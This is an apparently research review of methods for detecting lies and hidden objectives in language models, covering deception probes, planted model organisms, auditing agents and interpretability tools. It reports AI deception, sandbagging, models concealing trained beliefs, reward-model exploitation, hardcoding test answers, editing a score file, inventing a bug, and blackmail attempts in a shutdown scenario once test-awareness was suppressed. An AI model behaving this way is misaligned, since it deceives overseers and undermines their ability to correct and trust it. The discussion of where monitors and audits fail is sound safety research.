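*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) offers an explanation in which truth occupies two dimensions instead of one. In a simplified version, the first coordinate is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second equals the first for ordinary statements and has the opposite sign for negated ones. Ordinary truths are at (1, 1) and ordinary falsehoods at (−1, −1), so training a probe only on these doesn't determine which coordinate represents truth. A probe with weights of 1 and 2 scores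 ordinary truths 3 and ordinary falsehoods −3. But it scores negated truths, at (1, −1), as −1 and negated falsehoods, at (−1, 1), as 1, so it misclassifies both. Training on both kinds of statement solves this problem.

Negation was one obstacle, and Orgad and colleagues reported another in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), where probes failed to generalise across tasks.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a model might learn a truth direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so recognising whether a text is truthful helps a model predict what comes next. The paper's one-layer model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones. A direction learned this way would indicate whether a text is reliable, which isn't the same as whether the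 model is lying.

### From instructed lies to strategic deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried to detect the intention to deceive. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then gave it the same factual statement in both cases. They trained a probe on activations from all but the last five tokens of the statement. For "The blue whale is the largest mammal", this would include only activations from before the model reached the claim itself. Because the statements were identical, the probe had to use the effect of the instruction. The probe may therefore detect the task of lying, which a model could represent much as a function vector represents the task of finding antonyms.

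The tests were more realistic. In one, the model played a character with a reason to deceive somebody. In another, it acted as a trading agent that had used an illegal tip and then had to report to its boss. A third tested sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. The AUROCs were above 0.96, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026).

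Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also set a threshold meant to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, and reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies. But Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code set the threshold from the pooled scores of individual tokens, although the probe classified each reply by its average score. Long replies therefore influenced the threshold more than short ones. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold from the averages, the share of deceptive replies caught in the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports another reproduction, which caught 86.7% at the same nominal false-alarm rate, with an AUROC of 0.963. The ranking of replies seems reproducible, but the catch rate depends heavily on how researchers set the threshold.

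The false-alarm rate is also limited because it was measured on ordinary instructions, which are easy negatives, like the harmless requests in many harmfulness tests. It doesn't measure how often the probe would flag a model that had a reason to lie but told the truth.

### Transfer from one kind of deception to another

Using a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, Yoo and Skapars (2026, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*) trained a probe on the role-play scenarios and tested it on the others. GPT-4o, another language model, labelled the replies as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and the researchers excluded the ambiguous ones. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the trading scenario, but only 0.606 on sandbagging.

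The activations contained enough information to do better. Yoo and Skapars reduced them to 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-play activations varied most. Probes trained directly on the test scenarios using these components scored between 0.869 and 0.950. A probe trained only on role-play reached 0.929 on the harder trading version and 0.832 on sandbagging when it used the right 8 to 15 components, but Yoo and Skapars needed labelled examples from the new scenarios to find them. When a language model chose components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, the scores were 0.881 on trading and 0.662 on sandbagging, so an auditor without examples of sandbagging would still have a weak detector for it.

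Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies from Gemma 2 9B. Some came from MASK, a benchmark with prompts that pressure a model to lie and separate prompts that elicit its beliefs. A probe trained with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, but the results ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. In one example, the probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive when the model played a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions favoured protecting the company over telling the truth.

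Natarajan and colleagues then varied the training instructions, for example by asking for concealment or a white lie instead of general dishonesty. The choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. The best single probe, selected on separate examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but this figure is too optimistic because they used the test results to choose the probes. They also wrote new test sets for 16 types of deception. The probe designed for each type beat the general one on 12 of them but was among the three best probes on only eight. Several probes for different types, including evasion, exaggeration and forgery, gave highly correlated scores, so there may be fewer underlying directions than named types of deception.

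*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports much better transfer between kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on statements of one kind (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics) worked well on the other four. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changed an answer to agree with the user.

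To identify these lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model a science or maths question, first by itself and then with a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted the reply as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. The switch shows that the model could give another answer, but the user's claim may have changed which answer the model represented as true. In that case, the probe would be right not to detect a lie.

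Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from a measure of similarity between two probes. If w_A and w_B are the weights of the probes and Σ is the covariance of the test activations, the measure is

(w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. If probe B was trained on that kind of text and works well, a probe that agrees with it will work well too. An auditor who has no labelled examples of the new kind of lie can't train probe B, so the prediction doesn't help them.

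### Truth, or compliance with an instruction?

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests in which truth and its usual companions point in opposite directions. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. To establish what a model believed by default, they asked each question five times under an ordinary assistant prompt and discarded questions on which its answer disagreed with the facts. They counted any answer that contradicted this default belief as a lie, even if it suited the character.

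The first test compared true answers given by the assistant with false ones given by the character. Most probes did well, but the prompt alone was enough to tell which answers were false. The second test placed both answers after the character's prompt, so the true answer was unlikely and went against the prompt's instructions.

Three further tests isolated possible cues. In the likelihood test, earlier examples made a false answer more probable than a true one. In the persona-belief test, the character privately believed something false. In the compliance test, only the false answer followed the formatting instruction. One prompt asked for the sum of 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]".

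The table shows the AUROC for telling true answers from false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. A score near 0 means the probe nearly always ranked the two the wrong way round.

| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
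| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe, with instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The compliance results suggest that many probes detect obedience to instructions rather than truth. Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe avoided this because its training data included questions where the instructions called for the false answer. Its perfect score on the compliance test is therefore unsurprising, and its 0.976 on the character test is better evidence that it generalises. But probes probably also respond to other cues that haven't been found yet. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three isolated tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

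These cues also make some very high scores hard to interpret. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer between lies about geography, science and history in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but it used only 12 facts per subject. All the lies came from prompts proposing a "fiction game", while all the honest answers came from short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned this difference between the prompts. Natarajan and colleagues tested only English and leave open whether their findings hold in other languages.

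Researchers also disagree about which replies count as lies. In a test where the user told the model to pretend to be dishonest, Ying and colleagues labelled its *true* statements as lies because these violated the user's expectations. Von Klinski and colleagues' definition would instead count the false statements as lies. No probe could match both sets of labels, so some apparent failures to transfer depend on which definition is used.

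### How do researchers know that a model is lying?

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that there are too few examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception. A false reply might instead be a mistake, a conditioned reflex, role-play, or a sincere statement of a belief changed by the prompt.

A common rule, which *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) also uses, labels a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got something wrong that it otherwise gets right. This excludes most mistakes, but not replies in which the model is only acting. In one of Smith and colleagues' examples, a user said that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help them build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B knowingly gave a wrong letter but hardly tried to fool anyone, since it then explained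 that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan.

Labels can also be wrong simply because the answer marked correct is wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check one part of Liars' Bench, a benchmark of prompted and trained lies. The model disagreed with the answer marked correct in 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The model makes mistakes too, but label errors on this scale could considerably change a probe's score.

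Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that revealed a belief in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers. One model believed the user was female. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but said it didn't know the user's gender when asked. Cooney and colleagues discarded cases where the reasoning didn't clearly show the belief. They also tested whether the models used their trained beliefs in unfamiliar situations. The models trained on the user's gender acted on it in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with the other, which is evidence against a purely memorised response.

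They compared detectors on these models with detectors on prompted lies. One detector, from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), uses the pattern in a model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie, rather than the model's activations.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
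| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe comes from the threshold, since its AUROC fell much less than its balanced accuracy. To explain the rest, Cooney and colleagues took a model that had not been trained to lie and prompted it to keep the same secret about gender. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on this model, so its failure on the trained models seems to come from the training. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had a balanced accuracy of only 0.50 there and an AUROC of 0.68, so it detects this kind of lie only weakly, even without that training.

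A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This comparison favours it, because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. The trained models came from just two closely related base models. The study covered prompted lies in 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and all the detectors tended to work better on the more capable ones. It's unclear whether this is also true of trained lies.

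### Why a high AUROC may not be enough

Deceptive replies, like harmful requests, may be so rare that most alarms are false, even if the probe transfers perfectly. Suppose that one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and that a probe catches 95% of deceptive replies and flags 1% of honest ones. Among a million replies:

- 100 are deceptive, and the probe catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 are honest, and the probe flags 9,999 of them.

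That makes about 105 false alarms for each true alarm. If the scores of honest and deceptive replies are both normally distributed with the same spread, this probe has an AUROC of about 0.998. With the 73.2% catch rate that Cooney and colleagues measured, there would be about 137 false alarms for each true alarm.

A stricter threshold makes a larger share of the alarms true, but it misses more lies. Under the same assumption about the scores, raising the threshold until half the alarms were true would reduce the share of lies caught from 95% to about 54%. An auditor can instead ask questions that a dishonest model would have a reason to answer falsely, which makes lies more common among the replies. But the honest replies to such questions are also harder to classify, so a false-alarm rate measured on ordinary instructions may no longer apply.

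### One deception feature or several?

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their kinds of truth and lying together, and it worked well on every kind. This shows that a single direction can serve as a general detector, but not that the model has a single deception feature. Suppose three kinds of lie each activate a different one of three perpendicular directions, d₁, d₂ and d₃. A probe with weights d₁ + d₂ + d₃ would detect all three kinds, even though they share no direction. It would score zero on a fourth kind of lie whose direction, d₄, is perpendicular to the other three.

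A better test is to leave out one kind of lie during training and see whether the probe detects it, while controlling for cues such as compliance. Yoo and Skapars' results on sandbagging and Ying and colleagues' on sycophancy show that probes trained on only one kind of deception or truth often fail this test. Training on more kinds should help, but a probe that works on the kinds an auditor has thought of may still fail on a new one.

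Researchers can also test whether a single feature carries all the information about truth by removing the general direction from the activations and training new probes on what remains. If it does, every new probe should fail. Ying and colleagues removed several directions that worked across domains and still found others that were accurate on one domain and close to guessing on the rest. Models therefore seem to have both general and specific truth directions, although some of the specific ones may reflect quirks of how the researchers wrote each dataset.

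Interventions could show which of these directions the model uses. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ying and colleagues pushed activations along each direction and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's. On average, the specific directions raised this ratio by about 5%, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction might be a combination of specific ones, useful for monitoring but not for changing behaviour. The effects are small, though, and the test used factual questions that gave the model no reason to lie.

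The evidence counts against a single feature behind every kind of dishonesty, but it doesn't show how much the different kinds share. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the same direction in several cases where a model lies for different reasons, and check whether it then tells the truth in each one.

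## Can auditors find hidden objectives through internal features?

Training a deception probe requires examples of deception. An auditor looking for a hidden objective has no examples of it, because they don't yet know what the objective is. Auditing methods are also hard to judge on an ordinary model, since nobody knows what a perfect audit would find. Researchers therefore plant an objective in a model, which they call a model organism, and check whether auditors who haven't been told the objective can find it.

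### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early test of this kind, based on a weakness in how developers train chatbots. During training, a second AI called a reward model imitates human judgement to score the chatbot's responses. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot may learn to exploit them instead of giving good answers.

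One group of researchers, the red team, invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette. The red team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on AI-written documents that presented these mistakes as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also trained the model never to admit why it behaved this way, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

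The model went on to exploit mistakes it had only read about. The only link between these behaviours was the belief that reward models would rate them highly, so the red team concluded that the model had a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. They had different levels of access to the model and its training data, and one team got no training data. After the teams had investigated freely, the red team told them about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause.

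Three teams succeeded, and the team without training data failed. The breakthrough came when a team found the small part of the data that described the mistakes. It could then read the full list of them or ask the model what it knew about biases in reward models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which gives an outside assessment, also stresses that success depended heavily on the data.

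Questioning the model gave the teams some clues. The model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. When a team wrote the beginning of a private note for it to continue, the continuation sometimes revealed that the model was avoiding any mention of reward models.

Four teams are too few to show how much any one tool mattered, especially because their access differed in more than one way. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. It also notes that a real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains the problem.

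### How much did the autoencoder add?

The best team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and one researcher found the crucial data in 90 minutes. They gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features. One of these features also activated strongly on the training documents about reward-model biases.

The SAE feature may only have connected texts on similar subjects, rather than extracted knowledge that the model was hiding, because the prompt and the documents both discuss unwanted behaviour in AI systems. Anthropic tested this with semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. Using the same sentence as the query found the same kind of documents equally well, so the winning approach didn't require access to the audited model's internals.

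A second comparison was more favourable to the SAE. Suppose an auditor knows only that the model put chocolate in an omelette. A semantic search of the training data using that recipe finds other recipes. But while the model writes the recipe, features for reward-model biases are active alongside the cooking features, and switching the bias features on and off showed that they help cause the model to add chocolate. Semantic search can't link a document to a behaviour in this way.

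The researchers already knew the answer when they made this comparison, though. The comparison shows that the features contained the evidence, but a blinded auditor might not have noticed it. Anthropic concludes that the work doesn't establish whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

People can't play the game again once they know the answer, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models.

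The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating. It investigated every model 16 times with each extra tool. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The most successful tools didn't use the model's internals. In one, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. Two similar tools had the audited model write the user's next message (53.2%) or continue an answer that someone else had begun (51.6%). Without the helper model, none of the three techniques did better than chat alone.

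Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five internal tools: an SAE, the logit lens, two kinds of steering vector and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their average effect depended on how the audited models had been trained:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confessing | Average change from adding an internal tool |
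|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Imitating answers that don't confess | +6.7 points |
| Conversations demonstrating it | Imitating answers that don't confess | Little change |
| Documents describing it | Also penalising confessions | −3.5 points |
| Conversations demonstrating it | Also penalising confessions | −3.8 points |

Two internal tools beat ordinary questioning on eight of the 14 behaviours: the activation oracle and a steering vector based on answer openings that tend to produce confessions. The SAE and the logit lens helped little on any of the four kinds of model. A steering vector meant to make models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

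An SAE could help in some cases. With one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts using chat alone and in eight using the SAE. But it succeeded 14 times with the activation oracle, and 15 times with two of the tools that used a helper model.

Another model wrote programs that passed tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A tool can therefore provide the right clue without improving the audit, though a more capable agent might make better use of the clue.

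The scoring is also generous, since the agent isn't penalized for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. The success rates therefore don't show how often the agent would flag a harmless model, which a developer would need to know before delaying a release.

### Comparing a new model with familiar ones

An auditor can't easily tell which entries in a dictionary of features are unusual. Wu and Che (2026) tried to solve this in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* by describing a new model in terms of several models that researchers have already studied.

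They first trained one dictionary, the atlas, on a panel of k models. If h₁ to h_k are the panel models' activations on the same text, the atlas computes a single list of feature values z and uses it to reconstruct every model's activation:

z = E(h₁, …, h_k)

ĥ_i = D_i z

E is the shared encoder and D_i is the decoder for model i. Training minimises the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), added up over the models:

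FVU = ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than always predicting the average.

When a new model arrives, the auditor freezes the atlas and fits only a new decoder D⋆. This gives two channels of evidence. The atlas channel shows how strongly the new decoder uses each feature, with labels that already exist. The residual channel covers what the atlas fails to reconstruct:

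r = h⋆ − D⋆z

The auditor trains a separate SAE on r, where anything specific to the new model should appear. The values in z come from running the panel models on the text, so the atlas channel covers only what those models' activations can predict about the new model.

Wu and Che used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families. They trained one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, then planted three objectives in each omitted model. The objectives were to promote an invented dessert brand, argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, and advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

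To find the planted objective, the researchers ranked the residual features by how much more active each was on transcripts that showed the objective than on control transcripts. A feature for the objective ranked first in all six runs (three random seeds for each of the two models). On Mistral, they also tried two baselines, an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder, which is a single dictionary trained on the new model and one other. The first relevant feature had an average rank of 12 in the SAE and 9 in the crosscoder. These baselines did not rank the objective first, but an auditor who read the top 20 features would often have found it.

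#### Was the objective hidden?

The residual dictionary was trained on transcripts in which the model was already displaying the planted objective. For the dessert-brand objective on Mistral, 9,991 of the 17,056 token positions came from prompts that triggered it, and the unedited model expressed the objective on every such prompt. The best feature responded to phrases such as "signature mousse cakes", which anyone reading the transcripts would also have noticed.

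The experiment therefore shows that the method can find the internal counterpart of a behaviour that an auditor can already see and trigger, but not that it can reveal an unknown objective from ordinary text. The objectives were also unusually easy to recognise, because each involved a distinctive subject. A tendency to give slightly worse advice to some users might not have a feature with such an obvious name.

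The baselines' lower ranks could also come from their training text rather than from the lack of an atlas. Each baseline used 400 million tokens, far more than the transcripts contain, so they presumably learned mostly from general text. Training an ordinary SAE on the transcripts, without subtracting the atlas reconstruction, would show which explanation is right.

#### How much is left over?

The atlas left a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.59 for Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen, both new models, compared with 0.31 to 0.53 for models in the panels. This unexplained variance goes into the residual, which may also contain ordinary information that the atlas reconstructs badly, so a feature found there isn't necessarily peculiar to the model.

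For the Mistral models with planted objectives, Wu and Che report a much lower FVU of 0.117 on neutral text. The two figures may differ because one averages over coordinates and the other pools them. A few very large, predictable coordinates could then make the pooled figure look much better. Either way, it's difficult to say how selective the residual is.

An intervention gives some evidence that the residual features affect the planted behaviour. Suppressing a combination of the top six directions while the model wrote reduced the behaviour from 100% to zero. The control answers never mentioned it before or after the edit, so this comparison can't show whether the edit made those answers worse. Wu and Che acknowledge that such edits can make answers generic.

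They also found residual features in Qwen for law-and-order arguments and restrictions on the media. Suppressing these features reduced the share of answers framed around public order from 100% to 42% on their test prompts. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so the finding could not be checked against a known answer. The behaviour was unusual only relative to the four other models, and might not have stood out against a different panel. A weakness shared by all the panel models is more worrying for an auditor, because the atlas will treat it as normal. This would happen if, for example, they all recognised harmful Amharic requests poorly.

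### Reading objectives with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) translates an activation into words the model is disposed to say, and it doesn't need a panel of other models. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on the model from the auditing game in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They applied the lens at the start of the model's responses to unrelated questions, questions likely to trigger one of the 52 behaviours, and questions about the model itself.

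"Reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the top 25 words for all three kinds, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a model without the planted objective, and the ordinary logit lens showed neither word in the model with the objective. An auditor wouldn't need the training data or a prompt that triggers the behaviour to find these words. However, the researchers were counting two words they knew were relevant. A blinded auditor would see them in a list with words such as "assistant" and "chat", and might not realise what "bias" referred to.

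A second model was trained on documents about cheating on programming tasks, then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, and finally received safety training. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, made each answer begin with "I", and applied the lens at that word. The lens often showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", but hardly ever did so for a comparison model that had neither been trained on the documents nor learned to cheat.

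The words were already common after the model had read the documents, before any reinforcement learning, so they may have reflected what it had read about as much as what it was disposed to do. They became even more common after it learned to cheat and somewhat less common after safety training, which is better evidence that the lens tracks the disposition. The lens showed nothing on prompts that didn't involve coding, so an auditor who tested only general conversation would have missed the problem.

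#### Tests that the model recognises

The lens also gave evidence about Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model with no planted objective. In a test scenario, the model reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for nearly 30 words suggesting that the scenario was artificial. The model then stated that it was being tested in 3% of attempts, down from 71%. It tried blackmail in 13 of 180 attempts (7%), up from none in 180. In most attempts, it still refused on ethical grounds.

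This is the best example here of internal evidence changing an audit's conclusion, because behaviour alone suggested that the model wouldn't attempt blackmail in this scenario. The increase was measured against the unedited model, so part of it might come from general disruption. Removing the same number of unrelated directions would test this.

In other cases, the lens helped interpret misbehaviour that was visible in the transcript. During an audit before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program and invented one instead. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" before it had written anything that suggested deception. In another case, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation". These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such words appear when a model is doing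 nothing wrong.

### Internal evidence in system cards

One J-lens example uses a case from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's report on the model's capabilities and safety tests. In this case, the model received invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model didn't mention the results in its reply, but the lens showed "fake" and "injection" while the model was reading them, which suggests that it had taken the results for an attempt to manipulate it.

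*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used interpretability in its system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026). In both, Anthropic applied it to questions that nobody can answer with certainty by other means, such as whether a model recognised a test without saying so, or was reasoning about how a grader would score it. Most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools. Three of the paper's four researchers work at Anthropic.

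Used this way, internal evidence can raise a concern that behavioural tests missed. It gives auditors much less reason to dismiss a concern, because nobody knows how often the tools fail on these questions.

### Are natural behaviours as easy to explain?

To measure how useful the tools are, Karvonen and colleagues collected questions of a similar form whose answers they could check. They looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use, then edited the prompt to find its cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B wrongly said that a function called with the values 10 and 2 returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the highest was 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in one of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

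They then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. They gave it either the transcript alone or the transcript and the output of one internal tool: an activation oracle, an SAE, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in a short text. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied. Using GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro to make the predictions led to the same conclusion.

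The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same kinds of tools do better on planted behaviours. Training a model on a narrow subject can make that subject appear in its activations where it doesn't belong, as "reward" did in the multiplication question. An auditor can then look for anything out of place, but this doesn't help when something in the prompt causes a natural behaviour, because the activations contain only what belongs there.

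The experiment excluded patching and other interventions because these would have come close to performing the edit that Opus had to predict. It also didn't test circuit tracing, which might show the missing connection, and it covered only behaviours whose causes could be checked by editing the prompt. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also says that activation oracles give auditing agents no clear gains, but it cites work led by Karvonen, so this isn't independent confirmation.

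#### The training method can decide the result

The way researchers plant a behaviour in a model can make a tool that examines the model's internals look better or worse than it would on a behaviour that arose naturally. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, which they adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

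Activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the J-lens gave very different results depending on the training method. Habits were often harder to detect when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training, which resembles how a habit might develop naturally. They were usually much harder to detect when the model had learned them by imitating another model's answers. SAEs gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

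Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that make the behaviour harder for a tool to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 models that followed secret rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had reduced their conversation scores to 86% of the base model's. The logit lens tended to become more useful for finding a model's rule when retraining restored more of the model's general abilities. Across 19 models with other planted habits, success with the logit lens correlated with general knowledge at 0.76.

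They suggest mixing the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_trained

where q is between 0 and 1. A lower q preserves more of the original model but weakens the planted behaviour, so researchers have to choose a value that keeps both. This may make a model organism more realistic, though it can't guarantee that the planted behaviour has the same internal form as a natural one.

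Auditors can use planted behaviours to learn whether a method works at all and which kinds of training defeat it. But nobody has a representative sample of the objectives that arise by accident in ordinary training, so we can't assume that a method with a 58% success rate on AuditBench would find 58% of them.

### What does a clean result prove?

A clean result can mean that a method caught every known case in a test, or that an audit found nothing wrong with a model. The first kind puts a limit on how often the method misses. If its true miss rate is p, the chance that it misses none of n independent cases is

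(1 − p)ⁿ

For n = 300, this chance falls to 5% when p is 0.00994. An auditor who sees no misses in 300 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. The behaviour must be present in all 300 cases, because a harmless example can't reveal a miss. The cases must also resemble those the auditor cares about and be independent. Thirty versions of each of ten prompts provide much less information than 300 unrelated prompts.

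By the same formula, a method that found all three of Wu and Che's objectives could still miss up to 63% of similar objectives, even if the three were a random sample. Repeating the analysis with new random seeds tests whether the method is stable, but it doesn't add new objectives.

The limit also applies only to the language and task of the test, and none of these audits compares languages in its main results. The atlas was trained on FineWeb, a collection of English web pages. During the test with invented search results, the J-lens showed the Chinese character for "fake" as well as the English word, but the lens might not work on a Chinese prompt. Pooling languages wouldn't solve the problem, because if an auditor spreads 300 cases evenly over 30 languages and finds no misses, ten cases per language are only enough to limit each language's miss rate to about 26%.

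To test an audit in Swahili, researchers would first have to check how often the model shows the planted behaviour in Swahili. A behaviour planted with English documents might be weaker in Swahili, and the audit would then find less even if its tools worked equally well in both languages. Researchers could then run the same tools in both languages on models that show the behaviour as often in Swahili as in English.

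The second kind of clean result, an audit that finds nothing, is weaker evidence. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective and an auditing agent never flags a harmless model. If the agent finds 58% of hidden objectives, a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has one from 10% to 4.5%. If it finds only 22%, the average across tools for the hardest group of models in AuditBench, the chance falls to 8%. Flagging harmless models would make the agent even less useful.

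The blackmail test shows that finding no blackmail attempts can fail to predict a model's behaviour even within the same language and task. The model made no attempts in 180 trials, which would limit the rate to about 1.7% if the trials were independent, but they came from only six prompts. After the researchers removed the signs that the model had recognised a test, it attempted blackmail in 7% of trials on the same prompts.
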